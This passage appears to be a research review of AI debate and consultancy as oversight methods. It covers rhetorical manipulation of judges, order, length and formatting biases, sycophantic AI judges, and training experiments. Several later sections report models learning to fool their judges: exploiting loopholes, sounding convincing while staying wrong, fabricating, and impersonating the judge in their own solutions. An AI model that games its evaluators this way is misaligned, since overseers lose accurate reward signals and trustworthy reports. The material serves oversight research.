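The techniques helped whichever side used them, so they had almost no effect on overall accuracy. Judges were right about 51% of the time in both the ordinary and the altered debates. But the techniques could lower accuracy if a dishonest debater used them and an honest one did not. An 8.6-percentage-point shift from an even contest equals about 60 Elo points. If honest debaters normally have a truth advantage of 200 Elo points, the judge is right 76% of the time. Giving 60 Elo points to the dishonest side alone would lower this to about 69%, assuming the effect carries over to such debates.

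That assumption may be too pessimistic. These judges chose correctly between two suspects 51% of the time, little better than guessing. People who cannot tell which side has the better evidence may rely more on style. Rhetoric might sway judges less when they have a decisive, verified quotation.

### Did the wording alone move the judges?

Some of the techniques changed more than the wording. The longer speeches contained a second reason for the accusation, with supporting facts, so a judge who gave it some weight was not necessarily mistaken. Anchoring brought an early point forward and repeated it in the rebuttal. Jargon comes closest to changing only the wording, but its estimated effect is too imprecise to rule out zero.

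The researchers also selected the altered debates for their effect on AI judges. Six language models judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. They regenerated the debates that failed this test, a process similar to best-of-N sampling. The 8.6-point shift is therefore evidence that rhetoric can move people, but ordinary debates with some jargon or faulty reasoning may move them less.

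Compared with the ordinary debates, only second speakers gained from using one of the techniques. In ordinary debates, 71% of judges sided with the first speaker, compared with 67% when the first speaker used a technique and 50% when the second speaker did. The reported shift is half the difference between 67% and 50%. Only 72 people judged an ordinary debate, so the 71% may be high by chance. First speakers may also have already had such a large advantage that rhetoric could add little.

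### The advantage of speaking first

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any of the techniques. In the ordinary debates, people were right 75% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 32% of the time when that debater spoke second.

Liu and colleagues used the same speaking order in every version of each story. The correct side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so a difference in difficulty between the stories could look like an effect of order. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the correct side went first, and 51% and 29% in the other two. Running each story in both orders would separate the two explanations.

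The six AI judges read the same four ordinary debates and chose the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts. This is some evidence against the idea that the first speakers had stronger cases, though four debates is a very small sample.

### Noticing the manipulation

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed biased arguing. They reported it in 55% of the altered debates and 49% of the ordinary ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. In the altered debates, 88 of 297 judges correctly named the side that had used a technique. These judges had ruled for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Recognising the technique may have protected them, but because they were asked after the verdict, some may simply have called the side they had rejected biased. Judges who said they were familiar with the technique in their debate were no less likely to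 rule for the side that used it.

The judges' written explanations give some idea of what might help. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence, such as the heel marks, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, but they still sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time. Judges who relied on an inconsistency in the story or testimony sided with that debater in only 2 of 8 cases, compared with 119 of 188 for everyone else. Eight judges are far too few to support a conclusion, and they all judged the same story, in which a mother says her son left his packed lunch at home but it turns up in his school locker. A larger experiment could ask some judges to look for such contradictions and test whether rhetoric sways them less.

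### Length and order preferences in AI judges

Speaking order strongly influenced early AI judges. In *Debatrix* (2024), GPT-4 judged competition debates between four teams. It chose the last team to speak in 56 of 66 verdicts and the second-to-last team in the other 10. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-4's verdicts also depended on the labels given to the two sides.

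In the QuALITY experiments, Khan and colleagues found the strongest order preference in GPT-3.5-Turbo, while human judges showed little when they read debates. GPT-4-Turbo usually became less confident when swapping the answers changed its verdict, but it remained more than 98% confident in about a quarter of these cases. A judge's stated confidence is therefore not a reliable way to detect whether order has influenced it.

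More recent models differ in how much they favour longer answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one of them nearly three times as long as the other. A fair judge would call each pair a tie. The length score was the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. It was 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five models preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time, so they could all recognise useful detail, even though three of them also rewarded padding.

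The same study found almost no order preference, with scores of at most 0.04. But it measured this with pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie. Choosing between two conflicting arguments is harder, so order could still matter in a debate.

Formatting had the largest effect. Four of the five models strongly preferred answers with headings, lists and similar formatting to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. A debate experiment that controls length but not formatting could therefore still reward presentation.

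### Word limits and swapped transcripts

A strict word limit prevents a debater from winning just by writing more. Khan and colleagues required arguments to be 70 to 150 words long. They generated three drafts for every argument they needed and discarded those outside that range. If too few drafts remained, they shortened the overlong ones. The judge may still prefer longer arguments, and one argument can still be twice as long as another. A model trained against such a judge could learn to write up to the limit.

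Researchers usually correct for order effects by averaging the judge's verdicts on the original and swapped transcripts. A judge that always picks the first debater then scores 50%, however often the correct side came first in the original transcripts. Swapping prevents the order from favoring either side across the whole experiment, but it does not make the judge better at following the arguments.

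This works best when both debaters write at the same time. If they take turns, the second can read and answer the first's argument, so swapping their names or positions does not make the contest equal. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that turn-taking favoured the second debater when an AI model judged. Carro and colleagues therefore had both debaters write simultaneously in their 2026 experiment. The second debater's advantage may come partly from how language models process the order of a text, as well as from being able to reply.

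### Confident falsehoods

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested whether a confident tone could lead a judge to choose a false answer over a true one. They used questions about common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer. One copy of a model explained the true answer neutrally, another defended a false answer forcefully and without admitting doubt, and a third read both statements and chose between them. The researchers repeated this with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and ten word limits from 30 to 300.

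They counted confident mistakes more heavily than hesitant ones:

confidence-weighted error = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

Suppose a judge answers ten questions, getting two wrong with confidence 0.9 each and eight right with confidence 0.45 each. Its ordinary error rate is 20%, but its confidence-weighted error is 1.8 / 5.4, or 33%.

For most of the models, the weighted error was lowest when each side had 90 to 120 words. With longer statements, the error rose again for some models, including Mistral 7B, but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers contain too little information to judge, while long ones leave more room for emotional language. This explanation is a guess, because longer statements also contain more claims.

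The experiment shows that these judges sometimes accepted confident falsehoods, but not how much the confident tone contributed. The false answers were already tempting, so judges might have chosen many of them in any tone, and the researchers did not test the same falsehoods in a neutral tone.

### Rhetorical appeals to AI graders

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, came closer to changing only the rhetoric. They collected flawed solutions to problems from six mathematics benchmarks and asked 14 AI models to grade them from 0 to 5. They then added short appeals unrelated to the mathematics and asked for new grades. The seven kinds of appeal included flattery, sympathy, claims of expert approval and appeals to the grader's earlier judgments.

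In the four models with detailed results, appeals to consistency with earlier judgments raised the average grade in 22 of 24 comparisons. The largest increase from any single appeal was 8%, when GPT-3.5-Turbo's average grade on one benchmark rose from 3.88 to 4.19. Combining two appeals raised another model's average on one benchmark by 10.6%. Larger models were not consistently harder to influence.

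Hwang and colleagues conclude that every grader was vulnerable, but the average grade GPT-4o gave rose in only 14 of 42 comparisons and fell in the other 28. Claims that most people agreed with the solution lowered GPT-4o's grades on all six benchmarks. The researchers compared the strength of the appeals by averaging only the cases in which grades rose, which makes the appeals look more effective than they were overall. They also tested only flawed solutions, so the experiment cannot show whether the appeals would raise the grades of correct ones.

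Two simple defences did not solve the problem. Telling the grader to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some appeals but not others. Asking it to reason step by step tended to increase the effect of persuasion, because the grader often included the persuasive language in its justification.

In the test most like a debate, one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, compared two solutions to each of 100 problems. The first solution won 36% of the comparisons, lost 41% and tied the rest. With the most effective appeal, it won 42% and lost 40.5%. Nearly all the extra wins came from former ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the appeal raised the first solution's score by about 3 percentage points.

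Openly persuasive language may also matter less than giving the judge a plausible explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested explanations written with 41 techniques on AI judges that assess images. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric the explanations contained, and their ratings barely correlated with how far each technique misled the judges. A filter that looks only for flattery or emotional language would therefore miss many misleading arguments.

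### People and AI judges compared

Liu and colleagues planned to compare people with AI judges but left the comparison out of their analysis. In a rough comparison based on their published verdicts, the six AI judges shifted by about 25 points, calculated in the same way as the 8.6-point shift in people. But the researchers had kept only debates that changed the verdict of at least one of these AI judges, which alone guarantees an average shift of about 17 points. The difference is therefore poor evidence that AI judges are easier to manipulate.

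Comparisons that do not select examples this way show a smaller gap. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tested spoken conversations rather than debates, found that AI judges favoured longer responses by 17.3% and people favoured them by 12.9%. Some of this preference may have been reasonable, since longer responses can be more helpful. Soumik's test of formatting found a clearer difference, but it had only two human judges. Presentation affects both people and AI judges, and the size of the gap depends on the model and the feature being varied.

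### What an opponent's reply can do

Debate is supposed to protect the judge by letting an opponent expose misleading arguments. The experiments on rhetoric have barely tested this. Hwang's graders heard no opponent, and the debaters in Agarwal and Khanna's experiment each made a single statement without seeing the other's. The detective debates did include rebuttals, but the researchers kept the opponent's speeches the same when they added a rhetorical technique to the other side's. The opponent could dispute the accusation, but could not point out that the other side was hiding a weak case behind jargon or had offered a false choice. An ordinary rebuttal therefore did not cancel the technique's effect, but the experiment did not test whether a reply aimed at the technique would.

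In the QuALITY experiments, debaters could respond to their opponents' arguments. Adding prose to the quotations still made the AI judge less accurate, so the replies did not fully undo the misleading explanations. Khan and colleagues also tried debates of up to six rounds and found that AI judges were most accurate after one or two. Further rounds made little difference to GPT-4-Turbo and made weaker judges less accurate, perhaps because each round gave the dishonest debater another chance to persuade as well as giving the honest one another chance to object.

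## AI judges that agree too readily

Some AI judges give in to a claim made without any argument. Researchers call this sycophancy, a term that covers several behaviours. A judge may accept whatever a lone adviser recommends, drop a correct verdict when someone disputes it, or adopt the majority's verdict. A judge can show one of these behaviours without the others, and the first is the one that directly lowers accuracy in consultancy.

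### Trusting a lone adviser

In ordinary consultancy, half the consultants argue for the wrong answer, so an unbiased judge should agree with about half of them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, even before the consultants had any training in persuasion. Human judges in the earlier study by Michael and colleagues agreed with GPT-4 consultants about 44% of the time and with human consultants about 64%.

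Agreement rates have to be read alongside accuracy, because a judge that agrees often may be persuaded mostly by advisers who are right. In the mathematics tests by Elasky and colleagues, for example, reading the proposer's defence made the gpt-oss judge less reliable.

### Giving up a correct verdict

A common test of whether a model agrees too readily is to ask it a question, dispute its answer and count how often it switches. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether models are more likely to accept an objection when it comes from a user than when they judge the same text beside the original answer. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions from five collections. The researchers paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model, and the original answer was correct in about half the pairs. They then either sent the other model's reasoning as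 the user's reply, or showed both answers together and asked the first model to choose.

Seven of the eight models switched answers more often when the opposing argument came as a user's reply than when they compared it with their own answer side by side, although some of the differences could be due to chance. Llama 3.3 70B gave up 80% of its right answers after a user's reply, but 43% in the side-by-side comparison. GPT-4o-mini gave up fewer after a user's reply (27%) than in the side-by-side comparison (36%).

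The researchers also tried bare answers and casual remarks. The table shows averages across the eight models. Its last column applies the consultancy formula as if each objection came from an adviser who is right half the time.

| How the other answer arrived | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side with the model's own answer | 31% | 56% | 62% |
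| User's reply with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 61% |
| User's reply with the answer only, neutrally worded | 16% | 32% | 58% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is ..." | 43% | 65% | 61% |
| "The answer should be ..." | 76% | 93% | 59% |

The flat assertion in the last row, which gave no reasons, was the most persuasive. Models that saw it abandoned three quarters of their right answers but also corrected nearly all of their wrong ones. Their final accuracy therefore varied by only about 4 points, while their switching rate ranged from 24% to 85%. A test that counts only abandoned right answers would miss the corrections.

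Side-by-side comparison worked best, which is encouraging for debate, where the judge reads both cases together. But a user's reply also comes last in the conversation, which may explain some of its influence.

The length of the model's own reply also affects how often it caves. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a model that cannot finish reasoning has a single tendency to change its answer, so whatever suppresses caving also suppresses self-correction. When the model has room to reason, these become separate tendencies, and self-correction is the larger one. In their neutrally worded replies, Kim and Khashabi asked the model to answer with only a letter in a fixed format, so their figures may overstate how often it would cave if it could think first.

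### Following the majority

*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested whether judges copy other judges. Six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters labelled items from six collections as safe or unsafe. Each then labelled the same items again after reading one-line statements from six invented peers, who either all gave the wrong label or all abstained. For example, all six models first labelled "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe. After the six peers picked "unsafe" without giving a reason, all six models switched to "unsafe".

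On average, the models wrongly flagged 56.5% of harmless items when the peers abstained and 87.5% when the peers gave the wrong label. Majority voting among the six models amplified the effect, and the panel's false-alarm rate rose from 43% to 100%. Condorcet's theorem implies that majority voting amplifies errors when independent judges are each usually wrong. Six such judges who each wrongly flag 87.5% of harmless items would produce a wrong majority about 97% of the time, so once the shared message had made each model usually wrong, their errors did not need to be correlated for the majority to fail.

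However, deference explains only part of this. The same models had flagged only 36.4% of harmless items when judging alone, and asking them again in the presence of silent peers raised that rate by 20 percentage points. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about peer-pressure tests in general, and *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) includes a condition in which models reconsider without any peers. The models in the Hu and Qu experiment also followed 75% of pushes towards "unsafe" but only 17% of pushes towards "safe", so they seem to have favoured caution as well as following their peers.

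A judge's rating of someone else's answer can depend on which other people's views are visible in the transcript. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six judges rate identical answers with and without the views of six invented peers. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B gave higher ratings when the visible peers were right and lower ones when they were wrong. Four other judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the opposite, and one hardly changed. The analysis did not track whether each answer agreed with the peers, so these shifts do not show that Mistral followed the majority or that the other four went against it.

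A model's stated verdict may also hide a disagreement. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally. Researchers who use debate juries can guard against this by collecting each juror's verdict before showing it the others', because minority judges in the panels run by Carro and colleagues also drifted towards the majority once discussion began.

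### The judge that agreed 90% of the time

The largest gap between debate and consultancy came from the experiments of Khan and colleagues, where the GPT-4-Turbo judge scored 22 points higher after debates than with a consultant. Julian Michael, who had led the earlier study with human debaters, said in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this judge was far too easy to exploit and believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Arnesen, Michael and colleagues make the same criticism in their paper and specify that the figure applies to the strongest consultants.

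A judge that agrees with its adviser 90% of the time can be at most 60% accurate when half the advisers are wrong. It reaches that limit by accepting every right adviser and rejecting 20% of the wrong ones, which gives (1 + 0.2) / 2. If it accepts right and wrong advisers equally often, it scores 50%. The Khan judge's accuracy of 54% with a consultant would correspond to accepting about 94% of right advisers and 86% of wrong ones. A judge that agrees 72% of the time, like the untrained judge in the Arnesen experiment, can be at most 78% accurate.

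In a debate, the judge has to reject one debater every time, so a general willingness to agree cannot favour either side or create the same ceiling. A credulous judge therefore makes debate look better by comparison, even though the judge is no better at judging debates.

When people judged the same GPT-4-Turbo debaters and consultants in the Khan experiment, debate's advantage over consultancy was only 10 points. The AI judge's credulity probably accounts for a good part of the larger advantage it showed, but debate still had an advantage with human judges, who were harder to fool.

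### Repeating the test with a calibrated judge

Arnesen and colleagues tried to remove the problem by training the judge first. GPT-4-Turbo was badly overconfident when they asked it to state probabilities. They fine-tuned it on human verdicts from the Michael and Khan studies, covering both debates and consultancies. They then measured its confidence by the probability it assigned to each debater's name, rather than by the number it wrote down. The new judge was more accurate and better calibrated in both formats, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often it was right.

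Both debaters were Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, in a version that can process a whole QuALITY story. The researchers first trained it to imitate debate transcripts by people and GPT-4, then had it debate itself. Each debate had two rounds, and both sides wrote at the same time. For one chosen debater, the model wrote two alternative speeches at each turn, and the debate continued separately from each. The reward for a speech was the judge's final confidence in that debater, averaged over all the endings that followed.

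The training method was a variant of direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely, while keeping the model close to its starting point. The standard method records only which response is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used how much better it was. For two speeches with rewards r1 and r2, the target probability of preferring the first was

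P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r1 − r2)))

If one speech led to 70% confidence and the other to 50%, the target was about 80%. If they led to 52% and 50%, the target was about 53%, so the model learned little from a trivial difference. Each of the two rounds of training added 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions, and no step rewarded the debaters for being right.

They trained consultants the same way, using the judge's confidence after a one-sided case as the reward. On 433 new questions, they then compared debate with three ways of using these consultants.

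| Format | What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant, right half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, in separate readings that the researchers then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both consultants' cases together, with no replies | 75% |
| Debate | Both debaters' cases, with replies | 77% |

Averaging a judge's separate readings of the two cases cancels a constant bias towards advisers. Suppose a judge gives the adviser's answer a probability of 80% when the adviser is right and 70% when the adviser is wrong. It sides with the adviser in both readings, so half its verdicts are wrong. But the right answer gets 80% in the first reading and the remaining 30% in the second, so it averages 55% and wins. Averaging added 4 points even with a calibrated judge. Having the judge read both cases together added another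 3, which is consistent with Kim and Khashabi's finding that models choose better when they compare options side by side.

Most of debate's advantage in this experiment came from the judge hearing both sides. Accuracy differed by only 2 points between debate and double consultancy, and judges were as accurate after one-round debates, in which the debaters couldn't reply to each other, as after two-round ones. The debaters often wrote what looked like rebuttals, but Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that these affected the verdicts.

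The effect of training is the better argument for debate. The debater's win rate against the other versions rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 points. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. The consultants also became more persuasive. The judge accepted 36% of their cases at first and 50% at the end, but its accuracy showed no clear change. If accuracy stayed at 68%, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 14 points both for consultants defending right answers (from 54% to 68%) and for those defending wrong ones (from 18% to 32%).

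The consultants seem to have learned tricks that suited their particular judge. In the final version, 98% of the material quoted in the second speech had already appeared in the first. When an untrained GPT-4o judged the same models, the correlation between its win rates and the original judge's was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants.

Debate's advantage over consultancy was not due entirely to a credulous judge, since a calibrated judge was still 9 points more accurate in debate, close to the 10-point gap that Khan and colleagues found with people. The gaps may be similar partly because the judge was trained on human verdicts, and the 8-billion-parameter consultant was also a weaker adversary than GPT-4-Turbo. The steep fall in consultancy accuracy that Khan and colleagues reported did not recur, which suggests that the fall depended at least partly on the judge. Still, the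 judge became more accurate as debaters improved but not as consultants did.

### Advisers who choose their own answer

Another objection is that consultancy does badly because half the advisers are told to defend a false answer, a problem that calibrating the judge does not fix. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that researchers should let the adviser choose its answer and train it to be as convincing as possible. If the truth is easier to argue for, even an adviser with bad intentions will have to choose the truth to earn its reward. After training, the user takes the adviser's choice as the answer.

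Roger gave examples in which this beats debate. In one, the judge understands only Spanish, the evidence consists of quotations in many languages, and the adviser does not know about the judge's limitation. When a debate is about a text in any other language, the judge can only guess. But a Spanish quotation supporting the right answer would convince the judge completely, so an adviser who cannot tell which texts the judge will understand does best by always arguing for the truth. The user then gets the right answer even when the judge could not have recognised it.

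The example works only if the adviser does not know which texts the judge cannot read. An adviser that knew would lose nothing by lying about those texts, and long training gives it the chance to find out.

Julian Michael replied that he and his colleagues chose the 50/50 split to measure how much information a judge gains from each format, not as a practical way to get answers. That gain is harder to measure when a judge can score well just by deferring to an adviser who is usually right. He thought the fair comparison for open consultancy was a debate in which the model also picks its answer.

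Akbir Khan, who led the Khan study, objected to the assumption that true arguments are more convincing when there is no opponent. He could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who saw only one might accept it. In a debate, the judge has to compare them. When the false argument is more convincing, an adviser who wants to mislead will always choose it, so open consultancy does worse than assigning answers at random. Khan saw overseeing such an adviser as the whole problem. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable AI systems but thought that experiments would have to show when the difference starts to matter.

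A judge's accuracy score can mislead whether researchers assign the adviser's answers or let the adviser choose them. A judge that accepts 90% of answers, right or wrong, scores 50% when researchers assign the adviser the right answer half the time, which makes the adviser look useless. If the adviser chooses and is right 88% of the time, the same judge scores 80%, but that score doesn't show that the judge accepts 90% of the adviser's mistakes.

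In the open consultancy tests by Kenton and colleagues, where the model chose which answer to defend, judges found its right and wrong choices about equally convincing. They caught fewer wrong answers when the model had chosen them than when the researchers had assigned them, probably because models make their own mistakes on harder questions. Assigning wrong answers to the model therefore makes consultancy look less accurate overall than it would be in practice, but makes its errors look easier to catch.

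Roger said these results did not surprise him, because open consultancy extracts what a model believes but cannot catch the model's mistakes. He most wanted an experiment that trains an adviser to be convincing, lets it choose its side, and tests whether it learns to argue for answers it thinks are wrong. Kenton and colleagues could not test this because they only prompted their models, and Elasky and colleagues could not test it either.

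### What it costs to make a judge less agreeable

Calibrating a judge requires cases with trustworthy verdicts, and the benefits may not carry over to unfamiliar advisers. Arnesen's judge at first accepted only 36% of the consultants' arguments, perhaps because it had been trained on transcripts from people and stronger models. Roger warned that a judge trained with advisers who choose their own answers could learn to trust them completely and then give every argument the highest score. He recommended training the judge with advisers who are randomly assigned answers, even if the adviser will later be free to choose.

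Telling a model not to be sycophantic is easy but can backfire. In *SWAY* (2026), this instruction made Llama agree with users more, and made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus more likely to disagree. Leading the models through counterfactual reasoning reduced sycophancy to near zero in most cases.

Training can overcorrect in the same way. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models discuss trivia questions. At each turn, the models wrote several alternative replies, some stubborn and some accommodating, and the conversation branched from each. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus the points of every reply that followed from it. So a stubborn reply scored well when it kept a right answer, and an accommodating reply scored well when it led to a correction. The researchers trained some models only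 on examples of resisting persuasion, some only on examples of accepting it, and some on equal numbers of both.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B. In half the test conversations, the other speaker tried to talk the model out of a correct answer. In the other half, the speaker offered a correct answer to replace the model's wrong one.

| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Average |
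|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% | 58% |
| Accepting only | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Resisting only | 51% | 14% | 32% |
| Both | 80% | 69% | 75% |

Training the model only to resist persuasion left it almost unable to accept corrections. It also didn't keep more of its right answers, because in some runs it stopped answering questions altogether. The tradeoff was clearer in the smaller Mistral 7B, which after the same training kept 65% of its right answers, up from 25%, but accepted 22% of corrections, down from 66%.

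Balanced training also stopped the larger model from giving in when challenged with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The challenge cut its accuracy from 73% to 40% before training, but left it at 73% afterwards.

Balanced training may not produce a good debate judge. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues analysed when a smaller model trained this way changed its answer, and could predict 96% of its decisions almost entirely from the probabilities it already assigned to the two answers. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. Relying on these prior probabilities works for trivia, because the model often recognises a right answer that it failed to produce. A judge that has not read the story, or that shares a common misconception, cannot rely on such recognition and may hold on to a plausible error more firmly than before.

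More recent work finds the same tension in other models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models that deferred less to users were also less willing to revise their answers when given good information, with a correlation of 0.90 among open models. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that yielding to pressure and responding to evidence rely on overlapping parts of the network. Adjusting the network to separate the two behaviors brought only modest gains.

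The *Room to Reconsider* result suggests that longer reasoning could weaken this link. Kenton and colleagues found less encouraging results with judges, though they tested older models. Asking judges to reason step by step either made no clear difference or lowered their accuracy. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) offers a more direct way to test a remedy. Its benchmark puts user pressure and evidence for different answers into the same prompt, which distinguishes models that resist pressure from those that ignore the evidence too.

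Ordinary tests for sycophancy can miss a stubborn judge. A judge that ignores every adviser still agrees with about half of them, as an unbiased judge would, and it never gives up a right answer under pressure. Its fault appears only when someone offers it a true argument against its view. It would be useless as a source of rewards, because the debaters would get the same reward whatever they wrote.

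## Training debaters to win over a fixed judge

When researchers only prompt a model to debate, a weakness in the judge matters only if an argument happens to exploit it. Training is a harder test because it steers the model toward whatever the judge rewards. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains a certain fallacy, and the fallacy always persuades the judge. In a prompted test, this adds at most one percentage point to the judge's error rate. After enough training, the fallacy could appear in almost every answer.

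Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which loopholes this search finds first. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a judge's approval as the only reward. The judges could see the correct answer but still accepted some responses that contained no mathematics. Such responses were extremely rare at first, so the researchers taught the model to produce 14 kinds of them occasionally, at rates they controlled. For each kind, they then multiplied how often the model produced it by the share of those responses that the judge accepted.

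With 256 responses per training step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and succeeds 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A trick that appears in 1% and succeeds 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The model should therefore settle on the first trick, even though the judge accepts the second more often. In the 12 main runs where the model exploited a trick, it always started with the one that had the highest product of frequency and acceptance rate. The acceptance rate alone would have identified that trick in only 6 runs. In several runs, the model later moved to a trick that the judge accepted more often. These runs all used hard problems, where a trick may be the only response that earns any reward.

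Training against a judge can also raise the score without improving the answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded answers that the same model judged correct. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning, so that there would be many wrong answers for the judge to wrongly accept. Even when three judges from different model families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

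The false approvals fell from 72% of wrong answers to about 1% when the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the model's. However, this judge could solve about 93% of the problems the trained model had got wrong. The remedy helps much less on problems the judge cannot solve, which are the ones debate is meant for.

### Earlier training experiments

In 2023, Radhakrishnan at Anthropic trained Claude 2 debaters on the hidden-story reading task. Each debater wrote an opening argument without seeing its opponent's, and its reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred its answer. Training made the debaters more persuasive, and best-of-N sampling added to the effect. Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but Radhakrishnan was also training the judge and found no strong link between the debaters' Elo ratings and the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates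 with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later reported that, with a fixed judge, training debaters raised judge accuracy by 4 points and training consultants did not raise it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models without an opponent and asked people to check the models' answers within a few minutes. People approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely rose. In one version of a reading task, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41% to 65%.

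Researchers often cite this result as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, concluded that bugs may explain much of it. The training program had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), about a tenth of their average length. The model usually lacked the text it needed to answer, so it could learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed the problems in one of the experiments, training raised accuracy, but they did not repeat the tests with people. The original team replied that such cuts are common in practice and that it had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a hurried human checker.

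*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) supports the general worry but doesn't settle that dispute. It found that rewarding a model only for changing its audience's beliefs made fabrication and other bad behaviour much more common. The researchers got a more honest and more persuasive model by starting from a stronger one, giving it guidance on strategy and changing the reward to account for how it persuaded.

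### A proposer with and without a critic

Unlike these experiments, the August 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues measured whether an opponent stops a model from learning to fool a fixed judge while solving open-ended problems. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right.

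In one version, the judge read only the proposer's solution. In the debate version, it also read a critique written by the same model that wrote the solution, and the critic earned the votes that the proposer lost. The judge alone could solve about 67% of the held-out problems. The proposer started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was evaluating a model that could solve more of the problems than it could.

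To track the judge's quality, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts match the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge approves, and FN is the number of correct ones it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FP is the number of wrong ones it approves. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

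Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.58. Then suppose the proposer learns to win approval for 74 of the right solutions and 22 of the wrong ones. The proposer's average reward rises from 80% to 96%, but the judge's MCC drops to 0.24. The judge's accuracy falls only from 85% to 77%, so accuracy would show the problem less clearly. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

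| What determined the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, after reading the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy that the proposer lost by training on a judge's verdicts instead of the correct answers, but the absolute gain was only 2 percentage points. These figures come from three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one trained on the correct answers. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate reached a higher peak accuracy than training without a critic, but they warn that this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

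The results after the peak matter more in practice. Without a critic, accuracy declined while the reward kept rising, so a developer with no answer key would have seen steady progress and no reason to stop. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak for the rest of training, and the judge's MCC held up for much longer.

The proposer without a critic also began to insert remarks in which it posed as the judge or as an opponent. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposer that faced a critic still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other habits.

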